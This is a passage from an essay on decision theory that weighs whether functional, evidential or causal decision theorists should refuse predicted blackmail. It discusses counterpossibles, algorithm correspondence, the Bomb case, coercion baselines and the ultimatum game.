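The paper *Egan and Agents* proposes changing EDT instead. The agent looks for a feature of the situation that matters to her and is correlated with her act but causally independent of it, and holds it fixed. In evidential blackmail, the scandal is such a feature. If the researcher has even a slight chance of error, so that every combination is possible, refusing saves $100 million whether or not there is a scandal, and the modified agent refuses. But the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem are also such a feature, and if the agent holds them fixed, she loses EDT's reason for taking one box. The change protects her from the researcher by bringing her reasoning closer to CDT.

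It is also unclear how much EDT and FDT differ once both take logical facts into account. The forum post *Is EDT correct* describes a failed attempt to construct a case that distinguishes a "logical" form of EDT from a "logical" form of CDT in which some facts lie upstream of others.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If an FDT agent's procedure returns "refuse" when given a blackmail letter, it does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate paying, the agent has to suppose that the procedure returns "pay", even though that output is impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible.

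Schwarz has three worries about it. One concerns how mathematicians treat impossible suppositions. They might suppose, for example, that there is a largest prime number, to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if an FDT agent reasoned this way about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would hold a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

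Another problem concerns probability. While supposing that her procedure returns "pay", the agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms can entail that the procedure returns "refuse", and by the laws of probability, anyone certain of the axioms should be certain of whatever they entail. Her revised beliefs would then break those laws, although the expected utility formula assumes that her beliefs obey them.

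Schwarz also points out that the supposition covers every run of the procedure, at any place or time. It is then unclear which of the procedure's outputs for other inputs the agent may hold fixed. If she can't hold them fixed, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent only has to answer questions like "How would this predictor's forecast change if my procedure had a different output?" People already answer such questions fairly well, and she can do so without a complete theory of impossible suppositions.

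This reply works best for an agent who doesn't yet know what she will choose. She is therefore unsure of a mathematical fact, as mathematicians are unsure of the conjecture. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an agent who is almost certain she will take one box and still considers taking both. In doing so, she supposes something she is almost certain is mathematically false.

Schwarz suggests the simpler supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act." This is an ordinary claim that could have been true even if it is false. In retro blackmail, if the system had been the kind that installs the patch, its original code would have been different, and the researcher would have read that code instead. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She must also suppose that everyone who models her is modelling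 the new function, so she still needs to know which parts of the world would change with her choice.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that looks for this information in mathematical proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available policies and searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the outcome would follow if the agent's program returned that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The procedure finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because the researcher threatens payers. It does find a proof that refusing leads to it, because the researcher's copy of the agent would also refuse, and it can find this proof without being told where the copies are.

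This version can still make the error Schwarz described. For example, if a program only returns "low", the axioms prove that it doesn't return "medium". That makes "if it returned medium, the best outcome would follow" provable too, so the procedure may recommend "medium" even though "high" is better. The procedure doesn't make this mistake when evaluating its own choice. If it found a proof that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy and contradict the proof, so no such proof can exist if the axioms are consistent. But the procedure needs unlimited computing power, and it identifies the best policy only where a suitable proof exists, which is a serious restriction in a world with chance events.

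### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. In MacAskill's view, nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right.

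If so, whether a predictor is running the target's algorithm depends on how someone interprets the predictor, and so does whether FDT favours refusing. A very permissive interpretation would create another problem, because if some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's decision procedure, she would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined choosing differently.

MacAskill also argues that most predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might only check where people come from. An FDT agent would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this result, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how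 the predictor makes her predictions.

The concession does less damage to the argument for refusing when the predictor is a threatener. If he threatens all Scots because most Scots pay, his forecast doesn't depend on the target's policy, so the argument never applied to him.

Many cases fall between a crude rule about nationality and a perfect simulation. MacAskill imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more like a predictor, and argues that at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one. He finds it implausible that such a small change could affect what it is rational to do.

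Partial similarity is easy to handle when someone states exactly how similar two processes are. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An FDT agent therefore cooperates, and would do so at any copying rate above 75%. It is much harder to say what should change when another program resembles the agent's only loosely, or was written without reference to it. Levinstein and Soares allow a twin to run "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, which leaves open how close it has to be.

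In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares argues that a predictor might earlier have run the same algorithm that he uses to decide a simple problem, even if the two differ in every other way. He doesn't claim that he, as a whole person, can control the past. A threatener therefore only has to reproduce whatever part of the target's reasoning settles whether she pays, and doesn't have to simulate her memories or feelings.

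### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, a version of the theory from 2026, does without a general definition of "same algorithm". It relies on correspondences that the agent can find, check and use. Suppose *f* is her decision process and *g* is some process elsewhere. They correspond if there is a way φ of relabelling inputs and outputs, which can also be undone, such that

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every relevant input *x*. MacAskill's calculators correspond, because adding or removing a minus sign turns one machine's answers into the other's. What the sign means abroad makes no difference. The correspondence also needs to cover only the part of the agent's behaviour that matters, such as how she responds to a threat.

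The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she can expect from it.
2. She looks for likely correspondences between her decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if her choice also set the output of the corresponding process. She weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT takes it to behave.
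4. She adopts the best policy she has found if it beats the CDT baseline. Otherwise she follows CDT.

She can look for correspondences by comparing code, or by testing two processes on many inputs and trying to make them disagree. If someone claims to predict her, she can run randomised trials to find out whether he is tracking her choices or only a trait correlated with them. A gene that matched people's choices 99.9% of the time would fail this test, because changing one's choice doesn't change the gene. A resemblance between her brain and the US economy would not count either, because nobody has found one that she could use.

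The probability weighting also weakens MacAskill's point about sudden jumps. As a process becomes more like a predictor, the agent can gradually become more confident that it corresponds to her own reasoning. The recommended act will still switch at some point, but the two acts will then have almost the same expected value, as in any theory that maximises expected utility.

For a threat, the four steps again require comparing the false-alarm rate with the demand as a fraction of the harm. Suppose the agent thinks that a threatener whose model doesn't correspond to her decision process would threaten everyone. Her false-alarm rate is then the probability that the model doesn't correspond. In the virus story, she therefore refuses if she thinks the probability that it does correspond is above one third.

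The proposal also includes a brief remark that an agent ignores the correspondence and falls back on CDT when others try to extort her through this kind of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the four steps, because a CDT agent who has already received the threat pays, and a policy of refusing can do better than that baseline. The remark may refer to cases where acting on the correspondence would only help the extortioner.

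Pragmatic FDT makes it easier to say when a forecast is linked to the target's choice, but it doesn't show that she should act on the link once the threat has arrived.

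## Whether to refuse once the threat has arrived

Suppose a target agrees that the threatener's forecast depends on how she decides, and that refusers lose less than payers on average. She becomes a refuser, but the threatener makes one of his rare mistakes and sends her a letter anyway. Many philosophers think she should now pay.

### The dollar and the bomb

*On Functional Decision Theory* gives the simplest version of the objection. You can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer whose predictions are very reliable but fallible. You are certain that you will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent would answer that people who refuse rarely receive such demands, but Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." You can lose either a dollar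 or everything, and he thinks how you came to face this choice has no bearing on which option is better.

Schwarz doesn't claim that this refutes FDT. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. He accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the same judgement into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. Decision theories differ over how to handle uncertainty, and here there is none. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy this principle, and FDT violates it in his Bomb case.

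In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box is free but contains a live bomb, and if the agent takes it, she will slowly burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the forecast was Right. The predictor made only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts, and left a note saying that she had forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her again.

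CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left even though she can see the bomb there, because if her procedure returns "Left", the simulation almost certainly returned "Left" too, and the box would be empty. As a policy, taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, so it beats paying $100 unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her. If she values it at $10 million, the policy costs her far less than a trillionth of a cent on average.

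A defender might object that nobody should be completely certain of what a note says. MacAskill answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty, and an agent who is 99% sure that the bomb is there has nearly as strong a reason to avoid it as one who is certain.

FDT's recommendation in Bomb depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no note and no bomb, the predictor learned only how the agent behaves without a warning. FDT would then recommend that she take Left normally and Right whenever she sees a bomb. It recommends the fatal choice of Left only if the predictor forecast her response to the bomb itself, just as a blackmailer forecasts his target's response to his letter.

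### Rational irrationality

People who think the target should pay can accept that refusers do better. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that it is sometimes better to be irrational. Derek Parfit gave a well-known defence of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In an example he took from Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, although what the man does under its influence is not.

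Another of Parfit's examples is very close to Schwarz's. Two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb that could destroy it. He has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he uses them to force the other to work for him. The other man escapes by turning himself into someone who always and visibly ignores threats. One day the bomb's owner forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The other man ignores the threat, and they both die. Parfit thinks the man was rational to make himself ignore threats but irrational to ignore this one.

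On this account, the refusers' lower losses show that the disposition to refuse is worth having, but they don't settle whether each refusal is rational. The target has to acquire the disposition, because merely believing that it would be useful won't deter an accurate predictor.

### Judging the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should act on the best policy even in the unlucky case. They support this with Parfit's hitchhiker problem, in which many people intuitively favour doing so. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he leaves her behind, she loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

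Once an agent reaches the city, paying the driver gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT agents would keep the money. Because they know this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die. If he misjudges payers and non-payers equally often, someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, while someone who wouldn't loses $990,000.

An agent standing at the cash machine is certain where she is, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the $1,000. Anyone who accepts the principle as a constraint on all decision theories must therefore say that paying the driver is irrational, at least for someone who cares only about her own welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million before she chooses. Many people would pay the driver but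 take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust.

Critics can reword the problem too. Suppose that a predictor wakes a sleeper only if he expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. She is woken because she is willing to do it, and waking may be worth more to her than a leg. Yet almost nobody thinks that she should cut off the leg when the time comes. If framing makes the judgement about the transparent boxes unreliable, the sympathetic response to the hitchhiker is hardly more reliable.

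Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from consistency. CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves in advance to pay the driver or refuse the blackmailer, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as though already bound. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to call a procedure rational if following it would lead an agent to replace it. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency. They think that what is rational can change once the prediction has been made.

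An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would also pay for a blindfold, since she does better if she can't see the million. An agent who pays when threatened might likewise pay to make herself unreachable by letter. Both choices conflict with economists' usual assumption that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. FDT agents don't need such protection, because a letter doesn't change which policy they follow.

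Some defenders of FDT deny that their theory passes up guaranteed payoffs. If the driver is accurate, an agent who would keep the money never reaches the city, so being in the city with the money was never a possible outcome. This reply works for perfect predictors, but in Bomb and in the $1 case the predictor can be wrong. If the agent refuses in those cases, the predictor has made such an error, and she can burn to death. To defend refusing, an FDT agent has to claim that the rarity of this outcome still matters after it has occurred.

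### Bomb as a ransomware game

The 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT includes a new reading of Bomb in which the predictor is an extortionist and the agent is a company whose data he can encrypt. The company can pay $100 to recover the data or refuse and take a large loss. If it refuses, the extortionist has wasted an attack and drawn police attention, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside.

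The only addition to MacAskill's story is that a refusal leaves the predictor worse off, which explains why she would leave refusers alone. On this reading, a company that refuses and is attacked has lost on one branch of a game that its strategy wins on almost every other branch. Players often accept such losses in games, so the result shouldn't seem so strange.

The comparison makes refusal easier to understand, but it doesn't favour either side. The extortionist's motive changes none of the company's payoffs, so anyone who thinks the agent should take Right in Bomb can equally say the company should pay. The company should also pay once the data is encrypted under subgame perfection, a standard game theorists use to judge what players do on branches like this one. Real companies often have good reason to refuse, but usually because other extortionists are watching, and Bomb excludes that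 reason.

### Who ends up richer

Schwarz argues that whether FDT's followers "win", as its defenders often say, depends on what one counts. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Refusers can do better among everyone who might receive a letter, because fewer of them are blackmailed. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, ignoring how the agents got into them. Selfish CDT agents generally do best on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

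Even when we count everyone who might receive a letter, the best design depends on which world they live in. An engineer designing an agent for a world full of blackmailers who predict accurately would build one that refuses. The same engineer would avoid FDT in a world where somebody hunts down FDT agents and offers them only bad options.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no decision theory can do best in every problem, and limit their claim to "fair" ones. Informally, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on the theory behind that behavior. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, but a problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT is not. A problem with a blackmailer who threatens only refusers would also be fair, but it would not count against FDT. An FDT agent who knew about him would pay if threatened, so he would not threaten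 her.

Yudkowsky and Soares haven't managed to define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and agents who follow other theories may not. To treat the theories equally, we would have to compare Fiona's result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

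Schwarz objects that even the informal definition favours FDT. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings depend on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't affect. CDT and FDT disagree about whether the contents depend on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand".

He also describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT seems to do badly even though nobody punishes anyone. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and his life is much worse than that of a CDT agent in the same position. A defender could reply that families who follow FDT are more likely to produce descendants,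 but that counts in FDT's favour only if the comparison includes people who were never born.

The theories can therefore agree about every payoff and still disagree about who did better, because they differ on whether rationality is a standard for acts or for policies. MacAskill compares this to a distinction in moral philosophy. Rule-consequentialists judge sets of rules by their consequences and judge acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act may not have the best consequences. Refusing the $1 demand is right in this indirect sense. Critics of rule-consequentialism have long asked why anyone should follow a good rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. A target who has already received the letter can likewise ask why she should refuse when paying would plainly leave her better off.

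MacAskill instead assesses everything, including dispositions and acts, separately by its causal effects. On this view, it is good to be disposed to refuse, but the right act once the letter has come is to pay. This agrees with Parfit and keeps most of FDT's appeal as advice about what kind of agent to be. It also means the best disposition will sometimes produce wrong acts. FDT's defenders find that hard to accept, while its critics think it is to be expected when predictors reward people for being disposed to act badly.

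### The target who may be a simulation

Even a CDT agent might accept one argument for refusing. In a reply quoted beneath Schwarz's essay, the LessWrong user dxu argues that the person who receives the blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of the target, whom the blackmailer is considering in order to forecast her response. If she would refuse, she is probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

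He is right that a hypothetical person can't wonder whether she is hypothetical. But if the threatener makes his forecast by running a detailed simulation, the simulated target might be able to wonder. The mechanical blackmail problem, with its $1,000 demand and $1,000,000 harm, shows what would follow. The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The blackmailer runs one perfect simulation of the target receiving the letter, and sends a real letter only if the simulation pays.
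- The target can't tell from the inside whether she is the simulation.
- She gives equal weight to each recipient of the letter that she might be.
- She cares about the real target's money, even if she is the simulation.
- She follows CDT, so she treats the other recipient's choice as fixed.

Suppose she expects to pay. Then there are two recipients, one simulated and one real, and she gives each a probability of one half. If she is the simulation and pays, the blackmailer sends the real letter, and the real target pays $1,000. If she is real and pays, she also loses $1,000. Refusing costs nothing if she is the simulation, because no real letter goes out, but it costs $1,000,000 if she is real. The expected loss is $1,000 from paying and $500,000 from refusing, so she pays, as she expected.

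Now suppose she expects to refuse. The simulation refuses, so the blackmailer never sends a real letter and only the simulation receives one. She is therefore certain she is simulated. If she paid, the blackmailer would start the program, and the real target, who refuses, would lose $1,000,000. If she refuses, nobody loses anything, so she refuses, again as she expected.

| What she expects to do | Probability that she is the simulation | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing |
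|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1/2 | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse | 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If she is unsure what she will do, let *y* be the probability, before any letter, that she is a payer. She could be a simulated payer or a real payer, each with weight *y*, or a simulated refuser, with weight 1 − *y*. Her expected losses, each multiplied by the total weight 1 + *y*, are

- from paying: 2*y* × $1,000 + (1 − *y*) × $1,000,000;
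- from refusing: *y* × $1,000,000.

These are equal when *y* is about 50.05%. She should pay if *y* is higher and refuse if it is lower. CDT therefore supports whichever expectation she starts with and gives her no way to choose between them, even though refusers keep their money and payers lose $1,000. An EDT agent who made the first four assumptions would refuse regardless of what she had expected, unless she was already certain of paying, because refusing would be evidence that she was the simulation and that the real target was safe.

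The argument depends on the assumption about caring. A target who cares only about what happens to herself has nothing to gain or lose as a simulation, since she stops existing when the forecast is done. She therefore decides as if she were real, and pays unless she is certain that she is simulated. The argument also fails if the blackmailer predicts her choice by judging her character or proving something about her code, without creating anything that could have experiences. Some people hold that any accurate enough model of a conscious person must be conscious, but forecasting whether someone will pay $1,000 may require modelling very little of her mind.

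### Refusing without a new decision theory

A target who agrees with the critics that the act of refusing is irrational can still want to be someone who refuses. The most direct method is precommitment, if she foresees the threat and can bind herself before the threatener predicts her response. She then has no choice left to make when the threat arrives, so her refusal is not a choice the critics can call irrational.

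Another way is to change what she wants, for example by making her too proud to submit. Schwarz would rather build CDT agents with preferences like these than FDT agents. He expects them to do well in a world like ours because, although they would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, they would almost never face it.

He recommends the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) for a fuller account of how such behaviour could evolve. Skyrms studied a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer always costs money, but players who do it can survive once unfair offers have become rare, because they seldom have to pay that cost.

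The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose a man owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. A thief who thinks the man cares only about money can safely steal it. But the thief will leave it alone if he expects the man to go to court out of anger. Frank argued that emotions show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake, so others can detect them without having seen how someone behaved in the past.

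Pride, however, doesn't adjust to how well the threatener predicts the target. If not giving in is worth $10,000 to her, she refuses whenever the harm exceeds the demand by less than that. If he demands $1, threatens a loss of $5,000 and wrongly threatens one refuser in ten, refusing costs her $500 on average to save $1. In mechanical blackmail, refusing would be the better policy against an accurate predictor, but her pride is far too weak and she pays. An FDT agent who knew the false-alarm rates would get both cases right in money terms, though the proud target might reply that she isn't only interested in money.

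A vengeful target wants to hurt the person who threatened her, so vengefulness supports refusal only when refusing hurts him. The mechanical blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 if she refused, which gives her a reason to refuse. She would have no such reason if the threatener could publish the letters without losing anything.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to reach the same behaviour without changing what the agent wants. Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of player in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her given what others do, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that they can judge each other's dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

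Whether constraint pays depends on how good these judgements are. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 to each player and mutual defection 1/3, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *s* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *m* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *x* the chance that a straightforward maximiser successfully exploits one. Then the average payoffs are

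- constrained: 1/3 + *sm*/3 − (1 − *s*)*x*/3;
- straightforward: 1/3 + 2*sx*/3.

Constrained maximisers do better when *m*/*x* is greater than 1 + 1/*s*. If they make up half the population, they have to recognise each other more than three times as often as others exploit them. As with refusing threats, the policy is only worth having if other people can detect it well enough.

Gauthier then argues, and Parfit denies, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to perform the acts that express it, including those that leave the agent worse off at the time. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles both this proposal and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Parfit's coconut example directly challenges all three.

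Gauthier later retreated from part of this view. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker who keeps her promise to pay the driver passes this test, because she would have died in the desert without the plan to pay. Someone who carries out a failed threat doesn't pass, because she would have been better off never making it.

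By the same test, a refuser who receives the mechanical blackmailer's letter should abandon her plan and pay. If she refuses, she loses $1,000,000, whereas if she had never planned to refuse, she would have paid him $1,000. A predictor who knows that she applies the test can work this out before he writes to her, so he sends the letter.

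## Telling a threat from an offer or a hard bargain

A policy of refusing threats is useful only to someone who can recognise a threat. Like an extortionist, a shopkeeper who withholds bread until the customer pays leaves her worse off if she refuses, but a customer who refused on principle would get no bread. The payoffs alone don't distinguish the shopkeeper from the extortionist. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The extortionist and the target in effect negotiate a price for leaving the target unharmed, and both would rather agree than see the harm done.

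Scott Anderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion, agrees on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that most theorists take coercion to mean "threatening to do something bad to someone unless they do what you want". But he thinks this definition falls well short of being useful. One difficulty is that "bad" has to mean worse than something else.

### Worse than what?

According to *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010), most later accounts of coercion follow an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick counts a proposal as a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events (the baseline).

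"Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose an owner beats his slave every day and proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner should not be beating anyone. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

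The same rule covers a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, in which a drug dealer refuses to keep supplying an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. Morality doesn't require the dealer to sell drugs, but the customer prefers the normal course of events, in which the dealer sells them. Daniel Lyons and other critics objected to giving the recipient's preferences this role.

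Harry Frankfurt objected to the normal baseline. In his example, described in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the contribution of the person making the proposal. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods to buy, so raising his prices is not a threat.

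### Looking at the threatener instead

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes baseline accounts as "coercee-focused", because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. But the argument for refusing a predictor's threats depends on the threatener, particularly on whether he would leave a refuser alone.

This suggests a known-refuser test, which is whether he would still do the harm if he were certain she would never give in. If he wouldn't, the harm serves only to influence her, and she can prevent it by being a refuser. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar distinction using a "default option", which is roughly what an agent would do if he were simply pursuing his own interests. Trade makes both sides better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless she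 hands something over.

A simpler alternative is the cost test: a proposal is a threat if the proposer would be worse off doing the harm than dropping the matter. The two tests usually give the same result, since people who lose by doing harm, and gain nothing else from it, have no reason to inflict it on someone they know will refuse.

The following cases show where the tests differ:

- The mechanical blackmailer demands $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 by publishing.
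- A shopkeeper keeps a loaf unless the customer pays, and can sell it to someone else.
- Workers who have no better jobs to go to strike for higher pay.
- A state imprisons thieves in order to deter theft.
- A factory owner warns that he will close a loss-making plant unless the workers take a pay cut. At current wages, he would close it anyway.
- Someone demands $80 of a $100 surplus, and neither side gets anything unless they agree.

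| Case | Worse than the normal course of events? | Worse than the target is owed? | Would a known refuser escape it? | Does it cost the person who does it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Shopkeeper | No | No | No | No |
| Strike | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Prison for theft | No, if courts routinely enforce the law | No, if the law is just | Yes, if deterrence is the only aim | Yes |
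| Closing the plant | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Demand for $80 of $100 | No | Only if she is owed more than $20 | Yes | Yes |

Blackmail is an awkward case for the moral baseline. If a blackmailer holds letters that reveal a crime, he may be free to publish them, or even obliged to, and in that case his demand counts as an offer to sell his silence.

The strike and the plant closure look the same against either baseline, but a target should respond to them differently. If the union knew the employer would never give in, it might not strike. Workers who refused the pay cut on principle, however, would lose their jobs, because the owner isn't closing the plant to influence them. But an owner who would keep the plant open even without the pay cut has good reason to claim that he would close it, and the workers may not be able to check.

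Prison is a threat by the known-refuser test, because a state that punishes only to deter gains nothing by imprisoning a thief whom no punishment could influence. But thieves would be unwise to adopt a policy of ignoring the law. Courts don't usually release people for being impossible to deter, since others would then claim the same exemption. The false-alarm rate is therefore close to the rate at which courts punish everyone else, so refusing to respond gains the thief almost nothing.

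*Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses a related example, laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If a selfish person would by default walk past, such a law is technically extortion. But most people are better off with the law, and the essay suggests this is why they consider it legitimate.

The known-refuser test and the cost test don't measure how wrong a threat is. If a racketeer burns down the shops of people who will never pay, to frighten their neighbours, being known to refuse doesn't protect a shopkeeper, and the racketeer gains overall. He is behaving at least as badly as the blackmailer, but refusing him doesn't work. For someone deciding on a policy, knowing whether refusal works is more useful than knowing how wrong the threat is.

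The known-refuser test is less helpful with the demand for $80. The target could escape it by being someone who never accepts less than $50. But she could also escape a demand for $50 by being someone who never accepts less than $99. Her own insistence on $99 would count as a threat too, since she wouldn't make it to someone who never gave in. When two people divide a surplus, the test counts almost any firm demand as a threat, so she needs some other way to decide which ones to refuse.

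### The ultimatum game

Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game, which Skyrms also studied. In the usual version, played only once, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses a $100 version in which the unfair offer gives the responder $20.

The game is a simplified model of any bargain in which neither side has anyone else to trade with. In an example from the reference entry *Ultimatum game*, the only seller of a used car in town values it at $5,000 and the only buyer values it at $8,000, so a sale creates a surplus of $3,000. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that surplus, like a proposer who offers $1 out of $10.

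CDT and EDT responders both accept $1, for the same reasons they pay a blackmailer once his letter has arrived. So a proposer who can predict either of them offers $1.

An updateless responder can do much better against a CDT proposer. If her policy is to reject anything below $9, and he can predict this, he offers her $9 and keeps $1. She is then using refusal to extort him. If both players are updateless and take account of logical dependence, each would like to hold out and have the other give in. According to *Ultimatum game*, nobody has derived a formal solution to this from first principles.

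### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky suggested an informal solution. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she accepts every lower offer, proposers who can predict her will exploit her. If she rejects every lower offer, she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks her fair share is $4.99. So she accepts $5 or more every time, and accepts a lower offer *x* with a probability just under

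5/(10 − *x*).

The proposer keeps 10 − *x* when she accepts, so on average he gets just under $5 whatever he offers. If she also makes the margin slightly larger for worse offers, greedier offers earn him slightly less on average. The table compares this rule with the acceptance rates from one experimental study that *Ultimatum game* cites.

| Offer | Graded rule: accept just under | Responder then expects about | People accepted | Proposer expects from people |
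|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always) | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83.3% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

Both sides lose money this way. If the proposer offers $4, the responder accepts just under five times in six. She expects about $3.33, which is 67 cents less than if she always took the $4 and $1.67 less than from a fair split. He expects slightly under $5, instead of the $6 he would get from someone who always accepted. On average they waste $1.67 of the $10. If he offers $1, they waste almost half of the $10 on average.

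People reject offers of $3 or less far more often than the graded rule requires. *Ultimatum game* suggests a reason. Suppose a responder accepts $3 70% of the time, so a proposer expects $4.90 from offering it to her. Some other people are "doves" who accept $3 90% of the time, so he expects $6.30 from them. If he can't tell them apart, and more than one person in fourteen is a dove, he does better by offering everyone $3. To prevent this, a responder has to reject low offers more often, and the more often she does so, the more money both sides lose.

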